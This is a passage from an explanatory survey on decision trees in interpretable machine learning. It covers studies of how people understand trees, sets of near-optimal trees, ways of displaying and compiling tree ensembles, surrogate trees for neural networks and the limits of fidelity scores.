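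Following a given path is the task most like using a decision tree. However, the hierarchy was hundreds of times larger than a tree people could read in full, and the experiment didn't include node-link diagrams. Woodburn and colleagues describe a 2001 study that tested these diagrams with fewer than 200 nodes. Participants preferred node-link diagrams and icicle plots, and were slower and less accurate with treemaps. A node-link diagram is therefore a reasonable choice for a small decision tree, and an icicle plot is worth considering when the number of cases in each branch matters.

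### What people understand when they read a tree

A list or a table can also show a set of rules. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared trees with both. Business students who had never used any of the three formats classified cases, checked whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded the students' accuracy, speed and confidence.

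The results favoured decision tables in which exactly one row applies to each case. For the OR function, such a table could look like this:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A table keeps each variable in its own column, which probably makes statements easier to check. The result applies to beginners and to problems with two classes. Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models. Trees seemed easier to understand than rules, but the study measured only the students' opinions.

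In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied which properties of a tree make it hard to read. They used a dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, such as mammals and insects, because the subject is familiar. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves, with two to four branches at each test. Of the 69 participants, 52, including 19 data mining experts and 26 students, answered all 98 questions.

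| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say what would have to change to put an animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class, such as being a flightless bird | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Looking up one case in a tree is easy, but learning something general from the tree is much harder. On the last task, experts were right 89 per cent of the time and students 64 per cent.

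Piltaver and colleagues found that speed and difficulty depended most on question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf that a person needs to answer the question. In the classification task, they ran 18 comparisons in which only this depth increased. Answers took significantly longer in 13 of them, and participants rated the question as significantly harder in 16. More leaves also slowed people down, but hardly at all when the answer was near the root.

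When participants rated whole trees, their difficulty ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.57 with the depth of the tree, and only 0.17 with the number of branches at each test. These figures come from 11 trees, none of which participants found difficult on average, so they may not hold for larger trees.

A deep tree can be quicker to use than a shallow one. In a tree with four leaves at depth 2, every case takes two tests. If a deeper tree has leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3 that receive 80, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of the cases, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 tests. For this reason, Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the root.

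Participants also rated which of two trees was easier to understand, on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant no difference. Drawing the tree instead of printing it as indented text made the largest difference, at 2.31. Having four leaves instead of ten scored 1.92, and meaningful names instead of random ones scored 1.54. Boxes with colours and pie charts scored 1.1 against plainer boxes, although participants had been using the colourful style for the whole survey, which probably helped it. Placing the shorter branches on the left scored only 0.56.

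Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to teach people rules for recognizing, on their own, patients who needed further tests for cancer. The number of rules matters because too few leave out useful knowledge and too many overload the learner. The researchers found that comprehension depended on the characteristics of the tree, and they trained a model to predict which tree people would understand best. In further experiments on Crohn's disease, choosing trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification.

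### Why one tidy tree can mislead

A single record can determine which variable is at the root of a tree, although people naturally assume that this variable matters most. In the hospital example, suppose that 20 of the 100 patients have high blood pressure, and that 16 of them returned, along with 24 of the other 80. A split on blood pressure then has an average impurity of 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.40, the same as the split on age, so the algorithm has to break a tie.

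Now the hospital corrects one record, because a patient over 65 with normal blood pressure did not return after all. The impurity becomes 0.404 for age and 0.392 for blood pressure, so blood pressure goes to the root. This changes the groups below the root and may change all the later tests. If the corrected record had belonged to a patient over 65 with high blood pressure, age would have been at the root, with an impurity of 0.404 compared with 0.411 for blood pressure.

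The choice also affects individual patients. With the original records, a tree that tests only age is right for 70 of the 100 patients, and one that tests only blood pressure is right for 72. But the age tree predicts that 50 patients will return, and the blood pressure tree predicts that only 20 will, so they disagree about at least 30 patients.

A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. It is named after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. *TIMBERTREK* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool for exploring Rashomon sets of small decision trees. One of its examples uses records of criminal defendants to predict who will reoffend within two years.

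An algorithm listed every tree whose score was at most 1.05 times the lowest score. The score is the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, which favours small trees. If the best tree had four leaves and was wrong 33 per cent of the time, its score would be 0.33 + 0.04 = 0.37, and the limit would be 0.3885. A tree with five leaves that was wrong 33.8 per cent of the time would score 0.388, just low enough to be listed.

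The list for the defendants has 1,365 trees. The tool TimberTrek combines them in one sunburst chart. The inner ring shows the possible tests at the root, and each ring further out shows the tests that can follow. The size of a segment shows how many trees contain the sequence of tests from the root to that segment, and its hue shows the variable tested. Clicking on the end of a sequence opens one of the trees as a node-link diagram, where the width of each box can show how many training cases reach it.

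Every tree uses prior crimes, and more than half test it at the root. This is much better evidence of the variable's importance than its position in a single tree. By contrast, 33 of the trees use neither age nor sex. The other 98 per cent use at least one of them, so someone who saw only one tree could easily have concluded that an accurate model needs age or sex.

Leaving out age and sex doesn't make a tree fair, because the number of prior crimes may differ between men and women or between age groups. The size of a segment can be misleading, because trees that differ only in a minor test near the leaves are counted separately. A variable can therefore get a large segment from many small variations of its trees. A different penalty or tolerance would also change the counts.

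In a second example, 911 trees predict whether a car is acceptable to buyers. About half have the number of people the car can hold at the root, and the rest have its safety score. Any single tree would show one of these at the top and make the other look secondary. Wang and colleagues illustrate both examples with invented users, so the examples don't show how well real people choose between trees with this tool.

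There can be too many near-optimal trees to list. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Arslan and colleagues that produces the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point. A 2026 method called PRAXIS is not guaranteed to find every tree, but it runs orders of magnitude faster than a complete search.

### Displays for forests and boosted trees

If many different trees are almost equally good, a model can combine them. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the cases, considers a random subset of the variables at each split, and takes the trees' majority prediction. If three trees were each right 80 per cent of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 per cent of cases. Real trees tend to share errors, so the gain is smaller. Boosting trains trees one after another and gives more weight to the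 cases that earlier trees got wrong. Vidal and Ferry note that single trees rarely perform as well as such ensembles on complex tasks.

Nobody can read an ensemble of trees as a single tree. A forest of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 800 paths, and every patient follows 100 of them, one per tree. Displays for ensembles therefore usually show rules taken from the trees instead of the trees themselves. ExMatrix, for example, arranges the rules of a forest in a matrix.

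*VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2022) turns each path through a tree into a list of ranges. The path "age over 65, blood pressure under 140" becomes a minimum and a maximum for each variable, so with ten variables, each path is a list of 20 numbers. The program draws each path as a point on a flat map, where similar paths tend to be close together. A machine learning expert first picks accurate and varied models, both random forests and boosted trees. Someone who knows the subject, such as a loan officer, then selects paths that make sense. A flat map can't preserve all the distances between lists of 20 numbers, so neighbouring points may represent dissimilar paths.

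The final choice of rules also depends on the user. A loan officer who keeps only the rules she finds sensible may leave out the strange ones that a model relies on.

Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *DeforestVis*, use a surrogate made of stumps, which are trees with a single test. The surrogate can imitate any complex model, not only a forest. The stumps vote, and each vote has a weight that depends on the stump's error rate:

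weight = log((1 − error rate) / error rate)

A stump that is wrong 20 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is wrong 40 per cent of the time gets 0.41. Because each stump tests only one variable, the program can add up the votes for each variable and show them as a segmented bar. The user chooses the number of stumps. Using more usually increases fidelity but gives the user more to read.

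To justify avoiding longer rules, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues cite an evaluation of another tool, SuRE, in which people almost always looked at no more than two conditions at a time. But the total of any number of stumps is an additive model, with one curve per variable, so it can't reproduce exclusive or. That would require negative totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but in an additive model the two pairs of totals have the same sum. If the complex model relies on such a combination of variables, the bars can't show it.

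### Compiling a forest into one tree

A single tree can also replace a forest and give the same prediction for every input. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, present an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. It collects all the thresholds in the forest, which divide the input space into boxes within which the forest's prediction is constant. It then looks for the smallest tree that separates boxes with different predictions, and stores the solution for each region to avoid solving it again.

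The number of boxes is the product, over all variables, of the number of thresholds plus one. Ten variables with nine thresholds each give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, boxes. The problem is NP-hard, and so is just checking that a given tree matches the forest.

Voting is one reason the single tree can be so large. Suppose that three stumps, each testing a different variable, are combined by majority vote. They have six leaves in total, and so does the equivalent tree, which tests one variable after another until two votes agree. Nine stumps have 18 leaves in total, while the equivalent tree has 252. With 21 stumps, the total is 42 leaves, and the equivalent tree has 705,432.

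Vidal and colleagues tested their algorithm on forests of ten trees, each with at most three levels of tests. The table shows the average number of leaves. One version of the algorithm minimizes the number of levels, and another minimizes the number of leaves.

| Dataset | Forest, all trees | Equivalent tree, fewest levels | Equivalent tree, fewest leaves | Fewest levels, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
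| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Credit risk | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Pulsars | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |

On three of the six datasets, the smallest equivalent tree had fewer leaves than the forest. For breast cancer, it had 890 leaves, too many for a person to read, and took an average of 23 minutes to compute. Running time grew exponentially with the number of variables. A faster version of the algorithm took 0.28 seconds on average and matched the forest exactly, but its trees had about 20 per cent more leaves than necessary.

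Many of the leaves exist only for inputs that never occur in the data, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man. The last column shows what remains after removing every test that has training cases on only one side. The pruned tree gives the same predictions on the training data, but it may differ from the forest on new cases. Accuracy on test data hardly changed, with the largest drop, for breast cancer, from 95.3 to 94.6 per cent. The pruned trees still had 13 to 79 leaves, while the largest tree in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues had 11, so it is unclear how well people would understand them.

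*Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) combines a hierarchical display of the forest with a rebuilt tree whose tests can use several variables at once. A test such as "2 × age + blood pressure over 270" can replace several simple ones, but it is harder to apply by hand and to explain to a patient.

A less drastic option is to remove only the trees the ensemble doesn't need. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that removes trees and reweights the rest without changing any prediction. It repeatedly searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble disagrees with the original, and corrects the weights until no such input exists. Two methods from 2026 preserve the predictions only for inputs that resemble the data, which lets them remove more trees. The user then has to know whether a new case is similar enough for the guarantee to apply.

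## Decision trees as stand-ins for deep networks

A single decision tree can exactly replace a forest, because both test input variables against thresholds. A deep network contains no such tests, so replacing it with a tree requires fitting one to the network's outputs or deriving one from its weights. Either way, the tree is a substitute for the network, like the transcoders used to build attribution graphs.

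### Querying a network for its answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that papers on surrogates still cite. In ordinary tree building, the data run out as the tree gets deeper. If 1,000 patients are spread over 16 leaves, each leaf has an average of only about 60. TREPAN deals with this by inventing as many more patients as it needs and using the trained network to label them.

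TREPAN works as follows:

1. It runs the network on the training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's answers.
2. It picks the node where a split could raise the tree's fidelity most. At the start, this is the root.
3. It gathers at least 1,000 examples that would reach this node, inventing some if necessary, and gets the network's answer for each.
4. It finds the single test that best separates the answers, then tries adding more conditions to the test.
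5. It queries the network about each new branch. If almost all cases there get the same answer, the branch ends in a leaf. Otherwise, its node waits for a split.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until no nodes are waiting or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

The choice in step 2 depends on this score:

priority = share of cases that reach the node × (1 − fidelity at the node)

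A node that half of all cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.9, scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A node that a tenth of cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.6, scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The first node is therefore split first, although the tree imitates the network much worse at the second, and the tree may reach its size limit before the second is split.

The tests in step 4 can have the form "at least m of these n conditions", such as "at least two of: over 65, high blood pressure, earlier hospital stay". A tree can then represent the OR function with a single test, "at least one of x1 and x2", which treats both inputs alike.

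TREPAN generates artificial examples by drawing each variable separately from its distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the tests above the node. An example may therefore combine a newborn's age with an adult's weight. The tree is then fitted partly to the network's predictions for such impossible patients. Shapley values have the same problem when variables are correlated.

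Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, built directly from the data. The table shows percentages on test data.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA where copying of a gene starts) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
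| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees were also far smaller, averaging 10 tests instead of 155. On the other three tasks, its trees had fewer tests but more conditions in total, because each test could contain several. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a proxy for comprehensibility and didn't ask anyone to read the trees. Their networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units, so the results are weak evidence about deep networks.

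### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree whose tests give probabilities. At each node, the probability of taking the right branch is:

p = σ( β × (w · x + b) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w form a filter over the whole input, b is a bias, and a larger β makes the decision sharper. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the classes. The tree's prediction comes from the leaf with the most probable path. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree.

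Frosst and Hinton fixed the size of the tree in advance and trained all its filters together. They used a mixture of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities as targets, a technique called distillation. The probabilities contain information that a label doesn't, such as how much a particular 3 looks like an 8. They also added a penalty for nodes that sent nearly everything down one branch.

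On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a tree with eight levels of tests classified 94.45 per cent of images correctly when trained on labels alone and 96.76 per cent after distillation. The network it was distilled from reached 99.21 per cent. Distillation closed about half the gap, but the tree still made about four times as many errors as the network. On a collection of printed letters, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78 to 81 per cent, compared with 95.9 per cent for the networks the tree learned from.

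Some of the filters are easy to read. In a smaller tree, one node only separates 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the game Connect Four, the root separates games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre. But a full explanation of one digit in the larger tree consists of eight filters of 784 weights each.

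Frosst and Hinton don't report the tree's fidelity to the network because they propose using the tree itself to make the predictions. The path through the tree is then the real reason for a prediction, even if the network would have predicted something else, but the tree is less accurate than the network.

### Trees on top of a deep network

To avoid this loss, *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the last layer of an image classifier with a tree. The original last layer has one list of weights per class. An algorithm pairs the classes with the most similar weights, then pairs those pairs, and so on up to the root. Each inner node gets the average weights of the classes below it.

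To classify an image, the tree compares the network's activations with the weights of each node's children and turns the results into probabilities. It then picks the class with the highest product of probabilities along its path. For example, the root might give "animal" a probability of 0.45 and "vehicle" 0.55. If "dog" gets 0.95 among the animals and "car" gets 0.6 among the vehicles, the products are 0.43 for "dog" and 0.33 for "car". The tree therefore picks "dog", although "vehicle" had a slightly higher probability at the root.

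The network also needs extra training to suit the tree. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, a small network (ResNet18) classified 75.9 per cent of images correctly. With a tree as its last layer, it reached 61.9 per cent without the extra training and 77.1 per cent with it. On ImageNet, a stronger network reached 77.2 per cent on its own and 76.6 per cent with a tree.

The tree remains accurate because the deep network below it still handles the difficult step of turning pixels into the activations that the tree's tests use. The tree shows how the classifier chooses between groups of classes, but not how the network produces those activations. The names of the groups are guesses. Wan and colleagues took them from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, but the weights may group a bird with a plane because both appear against the sky. They tested the names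 on 71 kinds of object that the network had never seen. The node labelled "animal or vehicle" was right 74.8 per cent of the time, better than an ordinary network's 66.1 per cent, but low enough to suggest that the name is only a rough description.

Wan and colleagues also ran surveys, including one that asked people which of three images the classifier had got wrong. Participants found 237 of 600 errors when shown the tree's decisions and 87 of 600 when shown saliency maps. Guessing would have found about 200, so the tree helped a little, and most of the difference between the methods came from people doing much worse than chance with the maps. The task was harder because the researchers had hidden the tree's last decision, where about 37 per cent of its errors occur.

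In another survey, people classified very blurred images with help from both models. The tree and the ordinary network were each right on 30 per cent of the images, but 312 of 600 answers agreed with the tree and 167 with the network. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust. Since the two models were equally accurate on these images, the result is better evidence that the tree's explanations were persuasive than that they improved trust.

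### Trees that group the parts of one input

A tree can also describe a single prediction. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) presents a method that scores each word or image patch, then joins neighbouring parts into larger groups, each with its own score. For the phrase "not very good", the tree can show that "very" strengthens "good" and that "not" then turns the whole phrase negative. A heatmap with one colour per word can't show this. HEDGE, a 2020 method described in the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), works in the opposite direction, from the full text down to its parts.

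Singh and colleagues score a group by splitting the numbers in each layer into a part from the group and a part from everything else. They divide each bias in proportion to the two parts. At a ReLU, the rule is:

group's part after = ReLU(group's part before)

rest's part after = ReLU(whole sum) − ReLU(group's part before)

In the OR network at (1, 1), x1 contributes 1 to h1 and 0.5 to h2, where half of the bias is subtracted from its input of 1. Its score is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and x2 gets the same score. As a group, the two inputs score 2 − 1 = 1. The tree shows two scores of 0.5 combining into 1, as if the inputs added up, although either input alone would produce an output of 1.

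The procedure works with any method of scoring groups, and the choice of method changes the tree. With occlusion, each input alone scores 0 and the pair scores 1, so the tree shows a joint effect that a flat occlusion map does not show.

To build the tree, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring groups, extends each by one neighbouring part, and ranks the extended groups by how much their scores changed. In one film review, the network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase, which said the cast couldn't lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The tree showed that the score became wrongly positive only when the network combined the two phrases. For a photograph of a hockey puck, the tree showed that the network also relied on the player's skates.

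Eleven graduate students used these trees to tell a good model from one that Singh and colleagues had damaged by scrambling some of its weights. For film reviews, the students did significantly better with the trees than with integrated gradients or occlusion, but not significantly better than with the same group scores without a tree. For ImageNet, they scored above chance only with the trees, but the differences from the other methods were not statistically significant. With so few students, it remains uncertain whether the tree itself helps.

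### Converting a network exactly

The small tree that matched the OR network on zeros and ones tests x2 only if x1 is off. At (1, 1), its path is "x1 is on, so the output is 1", which leaves out x2. The mirrored tree tests x2 first, so its path at (1, 1) leaves out x1. Both paths correctly give a sufficient reason for the output. Neither shows that the omitted input was irrelevant, though a reader could easily think so.

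An exact tree for all inputs, including fractions, has to follow the network's own structure. Each ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on, passing its sum through unchanged. Once it is clear which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. A tree can therefore test one unit after another. For the OR network:

| Is x1 + x2 above 0? | Is x1 + x2 above 1? | Units that are on | Output |
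|---|---|---|---|
| No | No need to test | None | 0 |
| Yes | No | h1 | x1 + x2 |
| Yes | Yes | h1 and h2 | 1 |

This tree treats the inputs alike and shows exactly where the output levels off. It explains the network better than either tree that tests x1 and x2 separately.

The method extends to larger networks. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree with a linear model at each leaf. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) gives an algorithm for building such a tree, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies the idea to networks that control machines.

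The problem is size. Each unit in the first layer cuts the input space in two with a straight boundary. With m units and n inputs, the largest possible number of regions is:

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from m. With 20 units and two inputs, this gives 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions. With ten inputs, it gives 616,666, and with 20 or more it reaches 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Each region may need its own leaf, and every further layer can cut the regions again. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, explain that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so a network can be much more compact than the equivalent tree.

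*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster conversion that also covers convolutional networks and networks that process sequences. The conversion is exact for activation functions made of straight-line pieces and approximate for others. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that images may still be too demanding. They also expect that people may not understand the trees, because each test combines many inputs, so they calculate importance scores from the tree instead. In cases where they knew the right answer, they found that their scores matched it and that the other methods they tested, including common ones such as SHAP and LIME, did not.

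Monke and colleagues call these scores the "ground truth", though they note that people can interpret importance in different ways. An exact tree can't settle what importance means. In the OR tree, the leaf for (1, 1) contains the constant 1, so both inputs have a coefficient of zero there. A score based on those coefficients would be zero for both inputs, as in the gradient heatmap. Integrated gradients would still divide the credit equally between them, and both results are correct calculations on the same function.

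*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that turns networks into decision trees in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods for learning trees from data or queries. The algorithm uses the network's internal structure as well as its outputs. If only a huge tree can express what the network computes, the result will still be unreadable.

### What a fidelity score hides

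Most surrogate trees are small and approximate, so their readers depend on a fidelity score. Suppose a network is 90 per cent accurate on a two-class task, and a tree agrees with it on 90 per cent of cases. At that fidelity, the tree's accuracy can be anywhere from 80 per cent, if all the disagreements fall on cases the network gets right, to 100 per cent, if they all fall on the network's errors.

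TREPAN's results for promoters show that this matters in practice. The network was 3.0 points more accurate than the tree, and the two disagreed on 14.3 per cent of cases. Since there were only two classes, the network alone was right in 8.65 per cent of cases and the tree alone in 5.65 per cent. The network was wrong in 9.4 per cent of cases, so the tree reproduced only about 40 per cent of the network's mistakes. For votes in Congress, the tree reproduced 83 per cent by the same calculation. Someone trying to find out why the promoter network made mistakes would have learned little from its tree, despite a fidelity of 85.7 per cent.

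The disagreements can also be concentrated in one group of people. If a tenth of a hospital's patients have a rare condition, a tree could disagree with the network on all of them and still have a fidelity of 90 per cent. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines fidelity separately for each leaf, which makes some of these failures visible, but not when the group is scattered over many leaves.

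Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied the same question with surrogates that predict numbers, using linear models instead of trees. He measured fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On medical insurance costs, a surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Its R² for the real costs was 0.67, lower than both the network's 0.87 and the 0.78 of a linear model trained directly on the data.

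His experiment on Californian house prices tested the models on areas with different incomes. He trained them on areas in the middle 80 per cent of incomes. In those areas, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 and its predictions were clearly worse than the network's. In the highest-income areas, fidelity was almost the same, but the surrogate's predictions were better than the network's. In the lowest-income areas, fidelity fell to 0.29.

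These results count against using a surrogate to learn about insurance or houses, and against assuming that one average score holds for every group. They aren't an argument against using surrogates to explain models, because a surrogate that predicts badly may still describe the network well.

A high score doesn't show that two models reach their answers for the same reasons either. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models to see whether open ones could help explain closed ones. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation between their confidence in the answers was 0.72. When the researchers deleted one sentence at a time, the squared correlation between the resulting changes in confidence was only 0.45.

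The higher figure partly reflects agreement about which answer is right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 overall, but it fell to 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues split the questions by correct answer. The gap between the two kinds of agreement narrowed when they allowed for the correct answer, and it reversed when both models were right. The study didn't involve trees, but a tree is much less similar to a network than one language model is to another, so the tree's reasons deserve at least as much doubt.

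Surrogates for single predictions can also be unstable. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input, so a second run may produce a different explanation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measure this instability by comparing explanations from repeated runs. They note that ordinary trees can be unstable as surrogates and that their hard thresholds may fit a network's boundaries poorly. In their experiments on tabular data, trees with soft thresholds had higher fidelity but needed more computation.

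### Why tests on pixels and words explain little

In a decision tree, a test such as "age over 65" means the same thing for every patient, but a test such as "pixel 5,000 is brighter than 0.4" may concern a dog's ear in one photograph and a cloud in the next. If the dog moves slightly to the left, that pixel shows something else, and the tree needs other branches to recognize the same ear. A convolutional network avoids this problem by applying the same weights at every position.

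A decision tree needs many tests to detect even a trivial pattern. To find out whether any pixel in a 28 × 28 picture of a digit is bright, it has to test up to 784 pixels one after another. If each pixel is either black or white, a network can compute the same function, an OR of 784 inputs, with two hidden units.

Trees that test for individual words have a similar problem. A test for "good" sends "very good" and "not very good" down the same branch, so the tree needs further tests for "not", and still more for sentences in which "not" applies to another phrase. A reader could follow every test and still not learn that the network handles negation.

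The methods in this section avoid the problem by using more complicated tests. Frosst and Hinton's filters cover the whole picture, exact conversion uses tests on weighted sums of many inputs, and Wan and colleagues test the activations of a deep network. Each change makes the tree more accurate or more faithful but harder to read. Small trees with simple tests are therefore most useful for tables of data, where each column already has a meaning. State and colleagues restrict the surrogates in their tool to such data.

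### Using an interpretable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, which may include the case of the person affected by the decision.

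Rudin also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She wrote that when data has meaningful variables, careful work often produces a simple model that performs about as well as a complex one. In her best-known example, a few short rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

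The large number of near-optimal trees for predicting reoffending supports Rudin's argument. Vidal and Ferry point out that if many models are about equally accurate, people can choose a simple one with little or no loss of accuracy. They also quote a later paper by Rudin and colleagues: "understandable models have understandable flaws."

One objection is that her claim about accuracy doesn't carry over easily to images and text. The distilled tree for digits made four times as many errors as the network, on one of the easiest image tasks. Wan and colleagues present their trees as proof that accuracy and interpretability can go together, but those trees still rely on a deep network. Another objection is that a tree isn't always interpretable. State and colleagues call trees intelligible "unless their size is large", and an accurate tree may have to be large.

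Many people, such as regulators and customers, also have to deal with the model a company already uses. Vidal and Ferry consider explanations particularly important where an interpretable model isn't feasible, but they add that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

Rudin's argument is particularly strong against surrogate trees for someone who can choose which model to use. A tree's accuracy can differ from the network's by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If a small tree has a fidelity of 98 per cent, it can replace the network while losing at most two percentage points of accuracy, and its explanations will then be exact. If its fidelity is 80 per cent, it is wrong about the network in one case out of five and is a poor explanation. There is only a narrow range of fidelity in which a tree is good enough to explain the network but not to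 replace it.

An auditor of someone else's network can still use the tree to find possible problems to test for. Suppose one leaf suggests that the network refuses loans to everyone under 25 who rents. The auditor can enter a few hundred such applicants into the network itself, change only their age, and see whether the decisions change.
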